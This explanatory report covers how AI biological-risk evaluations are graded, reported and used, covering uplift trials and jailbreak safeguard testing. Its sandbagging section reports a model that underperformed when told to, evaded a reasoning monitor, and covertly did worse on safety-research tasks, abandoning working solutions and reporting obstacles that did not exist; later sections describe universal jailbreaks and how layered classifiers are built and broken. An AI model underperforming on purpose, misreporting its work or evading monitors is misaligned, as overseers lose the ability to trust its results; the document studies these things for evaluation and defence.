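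However, a scoring program checks only what its author thought of. On one version of the forecasting task, an agent could reasonably include or leave out one segment of the protein, and each choice led to a different final number. Lee and colleagues accepted both numbers. If they had not noticed that both choices were reasonable, the program would have failed some agents for a sensible decision.

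When the grader is a predictive model, its errors can also raise scores. OpenAI is retiring a DNA design test in which other AI models predicted how well each design would work. As language models improve, it becomes harder to tell whether a higher score reflects better designs or designs that the predictor overrates. OpenAI is moving to tests based on laboratory measurements.

### Grading by language models

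Many answers, such as a written protocol or an agent's explanation of its plan, are too varied for a simple program to score. Experts can mark them, but that is slow and expensive, so evaluators often give the answer and a marking scheme to a language model, called an autograder.

In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (2025), Persaud, Lee and colleagues had models write protocols for common laboratory techniques. Their autograder seemed to grade these protocols as well as human experts did, but they called the finding preliminary and asked for a more rigorous study.

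An appendix to RAND's tool study suggests that judging an agent's whole trajectory is harder. Lee and colleagues used autograders to learn more about how agents worked, such as whether an agent had planned to check its output. A jury of three language models answered nine or ten yes-or-no questions about each transcript, and the majority answer counted. To find good juries, the researchers tested 14 candidate models on transcripts whose correct marks they knew. For each question, a language model edited one transcript to pass and another to fail, and a biologist reviewed every edit. Later, the chosen juries marked the same transcripts ten times.

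| Task | Edited transcripts | Accuracy of the best jury | Accuracy over ten repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein design, fluorescent protein | 18 | 94% | 89% |
| Protein design, influenza protein | 18 | 89% | 67% |
| Forecasting, Lassa virus protein | 16 | 69% | 63% |
| Forecasting, influenza protein | 16 | 75% | 69% |

Half of the transcripts should pass and half should fail, so guessing at random would give about 50%. On the Lassa task, the repeat test gave 10 correct marks out of 16, and guessing would do at least that well 23% of the time. The higher figures are probably also too high, because there are 364 ways to choose three judges from 14, and with so few transcripts the best of those juries will score well partly by luck. The fall from 89% to 67% on one task shows that these figures are unstable.

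A judge can grade consistently and still be wrong. On the influenza forecasting task, Claude Opus 4.1 gave each transcript the same mark all ten times, but it marked only 62.5% of them correctly. Some judges refused to grade, including GPT-5, which declined both forecasting tasks.

The autograders were also given only the agent's messages and code, not its tools' output, so an agent that said it had checked its work could presumably get credit for a check that had failed. Grok got low marks on many questions because it showed little of its reasoning, leaving the autograders almost nothing to assess. The main scores did not depend on the autograders, so none of this undermines RAND's results. But an evaluator who relied on such a jury for a pass or fail decision would need far more than 18 validation examples.

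### Reading what the agent did

Someone should read a sample of the trajectories, no matter who or what grades them. OpenAI's staff found a leak this way in a test that gave a model five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target. Exactly one was correct in every case, but the model was not supposed to have that information. The name of a setting in the test environment revealed it, and some unfinished versions of the model detected this. A model with that information can score 20% by guessing, and OpenAI had set its threshold at 30%. The released version of Astra scored 0%, so its score would not have revealed the fault.

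Reading every transcript is rarely possible. Lee and colleagues considered it impractical for their study, so they used language models to search the transcripts for patterns, then read the selected ones themselves. Such a search may find only the kinds of problem that somebody thought to look for. Also reading a few transcripts chosen at random would be an easy precaution.

### Models that hold back

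The way refusals are counted assumes that a model is trying whenever it doesn't refuse. But a model could do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it sandbagged on a biology test, the developer might release it with weaker safeguards than it needs.

OpenAI tested whether it could catch sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Its staff told Astra to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous capabilities, and Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second model then looked for signs of sandbagging in Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. When the instructions also said to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of those from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging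 reliably.

This shows that Astra can hide poor performance when told to, but not that it would do so unprompted. OpenAI stresses in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade them.

In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on safety research without being told to. thezvi's newsletter post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, which quotes the report, says researchers noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks that were alike except that one looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such gap.

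The most likely explanation is excessive caution. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news account of the same report, states that the gap was still 5 points after OpenAI removed the runs in which Astra openly refused. It shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also removed every run in which the model's reasoning contained a brief ethical doubt or more. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities to influence decisions about its release, but could not rule out motives that never appeared in the written reasoning.

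Neither result is about biology. The question set in the sandbagging test includes biology, but OpenAI was measuring how well the model could hide, and the November tasks were all programming. The results still matter to biology evaluators, because tasks like theirs might lead a cautious model to do less without saying so. Those runs would count as ordinary failures, and adjusting for refusals would not correct the score. To check for this, an evaluator could use OpenAI's paired design, giving an agent the same harmless task twice, once with a neutral description and once with an alarming one, to see whether it does worse on the second without refusing.

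### Models that notice the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research spent three days looking for deception and sabotage in a nearly final version of Astra. In 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, the model's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo therefore thought the low rate of misbehaviour it saw was not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

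Awareness of being tested matters less by itself in capability tests. It might make a model try harder, as students usually do in exams. It becomes a problem when the model also has a reason to hold back. The rates of awareness are also incomplete, since they count only cases where the model mentions it.

According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra's successor showed more signs of awareness than Astra did and scored slightly worse on the High-level biology tests. Thezvi worries that this could be sandbagging, but admits to a general worry about sandbagging that goes beyond these scores. The slight drop is weak evidence, because OpenAI had also changed when the new models refuse high-risk requests, and scores can vary a little by chance.

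The helpful-only version of Astra did not do clearly better than the standard version on the Critical tests, which suggests that doubts about dangerous work were not holding down Astra's scores. But a model trained to stop refusing may still hold back for other reasons.

### What evaluators disclose

Readers can judge these choices only if evaluators report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report chemical and biological benchmark results when they publish reports with new models. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard assesses how well a developer reports a test, so a bad test can still get full marks if the report describes it properly.

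STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat the test relates to, how the test works and who grades it, how the evaluators elicited the model's best performance, the results, the human or other baseline, and the conclusions. Some criteria are alternatives, such as human and automatic grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Several cover the choices in this section. A report should name the exact version of the model, list the safeguards that were active, state the number of runs and the uncertainty, and say whether anyone compared an automatic grader with human graders. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer should show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body.

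Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in part or in full. None met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would overturn the conclusion. No single test met nearly as many as 16. The best-documented test for Gemini met 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it, and the best for Claude met 11 of 23.

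The comparison is a little unfair, because the reports came out before the STREAM standard did and the comparison's three authors had all helped write that standard, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The reports they chose were among the most detailed of the time, so the average report was probably worse.

An example from Reed and colleagues shows how a missing detail can mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format in which a model picks one answer. When SecureBio asked the models to pick every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues think scores on the easier format may have reached a ceiling, which hid the improvement.

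OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published more than a year later, is better on this point. It states that OpenAI used SecureBio's harder format. For each of the four High tests, it gives the number of questions, the threshold, an expert baseline, and scores with and without the adjustment for refusals. It also explains why OpenAI is dropping some tests, including the one with the leak.

Several of the old gaps remain. In the biology section, OpenAI gives no sample question, describes elicitation mostly in general terms, and does not say who or what graded the two open-ended tests or how many times it ran each one. It does report such details for the sandbagging test in the same card, giving the number of questions, three samples for each and 95% confidence intervals. OpenAI partly addresses what would overturn the conclusion by saying that laboratory studies of uplift might change its decision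 to treat Astra as High.

Independent researchers disclosed more in 2026. Liu and colleagues printed two of their three prompts in full and gave a refusal rate for every model and task. Lee and colleagues withheld their prompts but published their time limits, message caps and the poor accuracy of some of their graders. Neither group had a product launch to meet, and McCaslin and colleagues regard commercial deadlines as one reason developers' reports leave things out. The biology section summarises SecureBio's results but includes no independent confirmation that the details OpenAI left out are sound, and deadlines do not explain that omission.

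## From test scores to risk and release decisions

Even a well-documented score measures only what a model can do, while the companies' thresholds are mostly about what people could do with it. Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High level both concern help for people without expert training. The most direct way to measure that help is to give a model to some people but not others and compare how far they get.

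### How a trial measures uplift

An uplift trial needs participants who resemble the actor in the threat model and a harmless task with a clear test of success. Researchers randomly assign some participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest, the control group, to use only the internet. They compare the two groups to avoid crediting the model with things people could have managed with a search engine. The assignment is random because the most determined volunteers might otherwise pick the AI group and do better for reasons unrelated to AI.

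The usual measure is the risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it ("risk" here means the chance of success). If 30 of 100 people succeed with AI and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the ratio is 1.5. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.5, so AI might have made no difference or might have more than doubled people's chances. The baseline matters too, because rises from 1% to 4% and from 20% to 80% both give a ratio of 4.

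### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in a real laboratory. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields.

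The work used a harmless virus to imitate the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. It had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring RNA. The middle three were the core tasks. Participants received goals but no instructions and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

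Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment. The AI group then used the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed all the core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio |
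|---|---|---|---|
| All core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, all five combined | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. Its interval includes both AI cutting people's chances of success by three quarters and AI multiplying them by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

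The intermediate results favour AI more clearly. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. That is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. The combined estimate of 1.42 comes from a statistical model that the researchers chose after seeing how few people had finished. The model gives an 86% probability that AI helps with a typical task of this kind.

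People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

### Bad advice as well as unpractised hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. It found a cause of the low completion rates besides the lack of hands-on skill, which many readers had taken to be the main barrier.

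To assemble the DNA, people first had to choose the pieces and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original study, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials seemed to have chosen correctly, but only 12 finished the task. The notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. On their last attempt, 27 people used the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench was 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original figures.

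The 41% may be too high for everyone, because people who planned well may also have done the lab work more carefully. Still, the models often gave wrong advice at this stage, and finishing the DNA task was the only one of the 22 steps where the AI group fell behind. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

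### A fourfold gain on computer tasks

The study by Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, also appeared in February 2026. It used models from the same period, but all its tasks took place on a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did longer programming tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

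Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had answered. This comparison favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The design has other weaknesses. The ten people who alternated did so in a fixed order instead of a random one. Most people on the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, which gave them little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist without AI. A few people found questions from two public benchmarks online. These problems seem unlikely to explain a fourfold difference, but they make the exact figure less certain.

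The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Some novices must have asked poor questions, overruled good answers or failed to tell good answers from bad ones. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

### Why the two studies differ

In Zhang and colleagues' written tasks, a novice could get full marks by copying a correct answer from the model without understanding it. In the laboratory, a participant with a correct answer still had to find the materials, carry out the procedure and work out what had gone wrong when it failed.

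Errors also set people back more in the laboratory, where someone who assembles the wrong DNA may not find out for days. On a computer, anyone who doubts an answer can ask another model within a minute. The core laboratory tasks also all had to succeed, so one bad step could outweigh the benefit of a lot of good advice.

Little can be concluded from the fact that one headline interval ends at 2.62 and the other begins at 2.63, because one describes completion of a long project and the other describes accuracy on separate tasks. It is fairer to compare similar steps. Models showed some benefit for growing cells, where they could give ordinary step-by-step instructions. Choosing the DNA was closest to the tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study, but the 2025 models were often wrong about it.

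Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark scores overstate what novices can get from a model, because experts write the questions in technical language and include the right details. A novice may not know which details matter or notice that an answer is incomplete. The other study found a gap between models alone and novices using models, which is consistent with this explanation.

### Trials when the AI is an agent

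A chatbot's user must ask the right question, judge the answer and act on it. An agent can do the digital steps itself and check some of its own work, which narrows the gap between a model's knowledge and what its user achieves with it.

The DNA task figures give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 48% had a workable plan, and 41% of those succeeded at the bench, for an overall rate of 20%. If an agent produced a workable plan 95% of the time and nothing else changed, the overall rate would rise to 39%. Even if every plan were workable, the rate would be only 41%, because an agent without a laboratory robot cannot do the bench work. An agent could raise the rate further by diagnosing failures, but the trial did not collect the data needed to estimate by how much.

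Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the effect of models with added tools or laboratory automation. Human tests with agents have begun, but the evidence is more limited than for chatbots. The weekend project by Righetti and colleagues involved one person. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes a more recent exercise, in which teams used the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, quotes the system card at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

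These answers cannot replace a control group, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In the Active Site trial, participants without AI became more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped, while those who had it became less convinced. Anthropic's graders estimated that submissions made with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for those made with the earlier Opus 5.5. The submissions took two days, so the estimated saving is large, but it is still a guess because nobody tried to do the work without the model. A trial that gave the same scenarios to similar teams without the model would measure the time saved directly.

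### Do evaluations overstate or understate the risk?

Some sceptics argue that computer-based tests overstate the risk because they leave out hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI after the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, accept both points but doubt that they prove the sceptics right. Virologists do not seem to rank physical skill far above other obstacles, and many people already have access to a laboratory.

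Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations at the time made it plausible that AI could enable biological misuse by amateurs, but were not strong evidence for it. The Active Site trial has since provided the kind of physical evidence they wanted, and its results at least partly support scepticism that mid-2025 models could do this.

Another objection is about intent. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (February 2026) points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concludes that people with the skill don't necessarily want to use it.

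Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues instead that attacks may be rare because few people have both the skill and the wish to cause mass death, and that AI could give the skill to people who already have the wish. Suppose that in a country of 300 million, one person in a million has the wish, one in a thousand has the skill, and the two are unrelated. The expected number of people with both is 0.3. If AI raised the share with the skill to one in a hundred, the expected number would be 3.

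These figures are invented, and skill and intent may well be related. If trained biologists are less likely than other people to want to cause harm, the present number is below 0.3, and spreading the skill more widely would raise it more than tenfold. The record of the past 25 years is therefore good evidence about trained biologists, but weaker evidence about what would happen if many more people had their abilities. The record does show that skill alone rarely leads to an attack, so a high uplift score does not mean that an attack is likely.

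Those who think evaluations understate the risk mainly cite the delay between testing and publication. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, its results appeared in February 2026, and the analysis of the models' mistakes followed in November. By then, several generations of stronger models had come out. An earlier RAND trial found no significant difference between teams planning with and without AI, but it used models from the summer of 2023. Careful laboratory trials may always take so long that most people have stopped using the tested models by the time the results appear.

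Evaluations also leave out some work that AI might make easier. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of an attack is less well understood than the laboratory side. The operational side includes logistics, which may suit agents better than bench work does. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects biologists to hand their questions to agents that run specialised tools, and agents already did part of this in the 2026 tests.

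Both sides have a good case, because they are mostly criticising different tests. High scores on written questions overstate what a beginner could achieve in a laboratory, and a trial that found little benefit from the models of 2025 may understate what the same beginner could achieve now. Repeating the Active Site trial with current agents would narrow the disagreement. A similar result would strongly suggest that hands-on skill is a lasting barrier, while a much larger benefit would suggest that bad advice from the older models had limited the uplift.

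### Deciding on mixed evidence

A developer cannot wait for this dispute to end before releasing a model, so it has to weigh the risk of adding unnecessary safeguards against the risk of releasing a dangerous model without them.

In principle, safeguards are worth having if p × r × L is greater than C. Here p is the chance that the model has the dangerous capability, L is the expected harm if it does and nothing blocks it, r is the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C is the burden they place on legitimate users. If p is 5%, r is one half, L is 1,000 and C is 10, the left side is 25, so the safeguards are worth having. Nobody has reliable values for any of these, but the example shows why a company might protect a model it thinks is probably harmless.

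Anthropic reasoned this way about Claude Opus 4, activating stricter safeguards because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". ASL-3 was Anthropic's name at the time for the protections required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training. Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified, despite their doubts about the tests behind it.

Anthropic seems to treat doubt differently at the higher threshold. It judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and did not add the stronger protections. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. One possible reason is that protections for CB-2 would cover a wider range of uses and so hinder scientists more. Another is that the chance of a model replacing a world-leading specialist looks smaller.

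The evidence on Mythos 5.2 supports the second reason. No report from any team has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. According to the system card, the model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it cited papers with only a shallow connection to the problem and overestimated how new its ideas were. It could not fill the role of an outstanding specialist on a team that needed one. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but fairly complains that Anthropic did not state what score would have crossed the threshold. Without a fixed limit, a company whose models each improve only modestly on the last may find it easy to judge each one to be just below the threshold.

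Developers can also change the threshold itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy. Revising a definition may well improve it, but it also makes new verdicts hard to compare with earlier ones.

OpenAI relies more on numbers fixed in advance. It treated GPT-6 Astra as High although the model missed the threshold on one of the four tests. Anyone can check a decision based on such numbers. But the thresholds come from question sets, and a laboratory trial could show that passing them means less than it seems to.

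| Developer | Models | Main published evidence | Judgement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Exercises with expert teams | Short of CB-2 | Classifiers on the public version, vetted access to the other |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Four question sets with fixed thresholds | High | Safeguards required before release |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini models up to July 2026 | Red-teaming and trials with people | Critical capability level not reached | Refusal training, classifiers and monitoring in any case |

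The table does not rank the models by how dangerous they are. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average of any model that attempted all of ABC-Bench, yet a month after that benchmark came out, Google DeepMind still considered all its models below its critical level. Google may have set its level higher than its competitors did, or it may give less weight to tests of this kind. Outsiders cannot tell which, because so few details have been published.

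A model's classification also does not settle how strict its safeguards should be. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic reduced biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% because too many had stopped harmless work. It continued to block sensitive areas such as virology and toxicology. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic also invites biomedical organisations to apply for the less restricted model. Both measures reduce C, the burden on legitimate users, which makes it easier to justify keeping safeguards on a model whose danger is uncertain. They are worthwhile only if the remaining protections work, and checking that requires a different kind of test.

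### A fixed rule for deciding when uplift matters

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, propose the kind of rule that Mowshowitz found missing. Their paper is titled *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Before a trial begins, the framework fixes who may take part, which parts of an attack the trial covers, and what result counts as material uplift.

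The researchers tried the method on an unreleased model with 527 participants across the four domains. Everyone wrote a plan for a fictional attack, and nobody carried anything out. In biology, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a biology degree. One group of 49 wrote plans with the model, and 45 wrote them with only a search engine. Another 45 wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. This design separates the model's help in starting a plan from its help in improving one. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

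Uplift counts as material if at least one score improves in both comparisons by at least 10% of the scale, and the improvement is statistically significant after correcting for the number of scores. Under the framework, a model exceeds the threshold only if uplift is material, at least 10% of plans contain expert-level instruction, more than 70% contain technical instruction, and the estimated chances of success are above a level based on past attacks.

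Of the biology plans made with the model, 96% contained technical instruction, and experts rated the instruction in 19% as expert-level. But the model gave no material uplift, and the estimated chances of success stayed below the required level, so the verdict for biology was no. Only the radiological domain showed material uplift. Amazon then added training against the relevant requests and updated its content filter, and the model passed when the researchers retested it. An evaluator who looked only at the quality of the model's instructions would have flagged the model in all four domains.

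The framework would have changed OpenAI's decision on Astra. Astra almost certainly meets the condition on expert instruction, since it scored far above the average virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test. But the four High tests cover only part of an attack, and they cannot establish material uplift because they involved no novices and no control group. Under the framework, OpenAI could not have concluded that Astra exceeded the threshold without first running a trial. It would still have needed a rule for what to do with the model in the meantime.

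The framework is therefore better at confirming a danger than at ruling one out. In the Active Site trial's cell-growing task, for example, people with AI did 13.5 percentage points better, more than a tenth of the scale, but the result just missed statistical significance. Under a rule like the framework's, this would count as no material uplift. Yet the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 29 points, so the trial did not rule out a large effect. Given this result, a developer would turn on safeguards if it required proof of safety, but not if it required proof of uplift.

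The 10% requirement also suits common outcomes better than rare ones. The lowest of the experts' average estimates was a 2.6% chance that the biological plans made with the model would cause mass casualties. If a model raised such a chance from 1% to 10%, the outcome would be ten times as likely, but the increase would be only nine percentage points, below the required ten. A limit on the ratio would catch this increase, though estimates of such small chances are unreliable.

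A developer could keep the advance commitments and reverse the burden of proof, treating a model as dangerous until a trial shows that any uplift is smaller than a fixed amount. This would require large, expensive trials. Suppose 55% of people succeed without AI and the model makes no difference. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a ten-percentage-point gain with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 300 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site had.

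## Testing jailbreak safeguards before release

A trial can show that a model needs safeguards, but to learn whether those safeguards work, testers have to act like real attackers. Attackers learn from each failure and try something else, so a system that withstands every attack on a fixed list may still fail against a new one.

### The layers and their gaps

Developers combine several safeguards, hoping that if an attack gets past one, another will stop it. Refusal training is the innermost layer. In July 2025, OpenAI tested this layer by itself on ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use tools. The model responded safely to 87.9% of prompts from experienced red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety. Refusal training changes how a model tends to respond but doesn't remove its knowledge, so an unusual request may still get a harmful answer.

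Input and output classifiers cover some of this gap. An input classifier can stop a request before the model answers, but it must judge the request without seeing the answer. An output classifier checks the answer, but may misjudge it if it isn't given the rest of the conversation. Both are usually smaller than the model they protect. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if the developer doesn't improve the classifiers along with it.

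Probes on the model's internal activity take very little compute to run. According to OpenAI, when probes detect a suspicious pattern in GPT-6 Astra, the reply pauses while a separate check assesses whether the content is harmful. Patterns of activity differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new probes for each one.

Account-level measures can catch a user whose individual requests all looked acceptable. OpenAI may suspend an account or apply stricter refusals to it, but these measures often come late. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that hundreds of people began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in summer 2025. OpenAI banned accounts involved in these exchanges, but experts who examined some of the conversations judged part of the information dangerously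 accurate. A banned user can also return with another account.

Vetted access gives approved scientists a less restricted model, so its safety depends on the vetting. But an approved organisation may employ someone with bad intentions or lose control of an account, so OpenAI still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

Falling back to a weaker model, as Claude Fable does, limits the damage from false alarms, because a scientist whose harmless question triggers the classifier gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none. This makes it easier for Anthropic to block a wide range of topics. Anthropic's apps tell the user when another model has answered. The arrangement is only as safe as the weaker model and its safeguards.

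ChatGPT agent's test results give a rough idea of how much layered safeguards can help. About 12% of the red-teamers' prompts got past refusal training. In separate tests, the two stages of OpenAI's monitoring system caught 96.0% and 83.8% of the content they should have caught, so together they would miss about 20%. If all the layers failed independently, about 2.4% of the prompts would get an unsafe answer. Getting 20 such answers would take roughly 850 attempts, and the account would probably attract attention long before then.

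A universal jailbreak removes the protection of independent layers because one method beats all of them. Someone using it could get 20 answers in about 20 attempts. Developers therefore want layers with different weaknesses, which is why OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers.

### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example of such a defence. Their constitution is a written description of what they should block and allow. For example, it might allow questions about how vaccines work and forbid help with growing a dangerous virus. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic used the constitution to generate many artificial training examples, varied them to make the classifiers more robust, and added a large pool of harmless text to limit false alarms. If a new threat emerges, staff can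 revise the constitution and generate new examples.

The 2025 system had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. It did well over thousands of hours of red-teaming, but it required 23% more compute and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its practical use. Later tests also found weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic then redesigned the system in three steps.

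Anthropic first replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges each part of the reply together with the request. This made the system harder to jailbreak but increased the compute needed to run it by 50%. The company then added a smaller classifier to screen all the traffic and pass about 10% of it to the exchange classifier. Finally, it replaced the smaller classifier with a probe.

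The probe calculates a score from the model's internal activity at each token. In its simplest form, the estimated probability that a conversation is harmful is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = w·x + b.

Here x is a long list of numbers describing the model's activity, w is a list of learned weights, and b is a learned constant. The probability is 50% when z is 0 and 95% when z is 3.

Training such a probe is awkward because each example has one label for the whole conversation. A harmful conversation may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and a probe that learned to flag those paragraphs would also flag many innocent users. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged z over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm, and weighted each position in the text in proportion to e^z when calculating the training error.

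Suppose three positions have average scores of −2, 0 and 3. Their weights are about 1%, 5% and 95%, so almost all of the training error comes from the third. The probe therefore gets almost no penalty for rating the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless, but a large one for a single confident false alarm in a harmless conversation. This weighting suits a system that checks text as the model writes it, where one alarm can end the reply.

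The probe needs little computation because it reuses numbers the model has already calculated. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on both scores, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The combination worked better than either alone on a stored set of about 7,000 red-team conversations, probably because a probe and a classifier make less similar mistakes than two classifiers do.

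### What a test has to measure

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides the testing of misuse safeguards into five steps. A developer should state what the safeguards must prevent, list the safeguards it plans to use, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. Outside organisations should gather some of the evidence or review it. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

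Readers need a statement of what the safeguards must prevent to interpret the test results. It should specify the attacker, because safeguards that stop a beginner may not stop a group with its own jailbreaking specialist. For biological misuse, the evidence must cover whether a universal jailbreak exists, how much expert time it takes to find one, how useful the resulting answers are, and how often the safeguards block legitimate work.

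Testers define a "universal" jailbreak differently. In Anthropic's tests, a jailbreak had to get detailed answers to all eight target questions. The research nonprofit FAR.AI requires success on more than 75% of harmful requests in one domain. A jailbreak that answered seven of Anthropic's eight questions would therefore be universal under FAR.AI's rule but not under Anthropic's. A claim that testers found no universal jailbreak means little unless it includes the definition they used.

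The time experts take to break a safeguard is a better measure than pass or fail, because determined experts have usually found a way through eventually. That time depends on who the experts are and what access they have. For example, a tester who can see why a safeguard blocked an attempt will usually work faster than one who can't.

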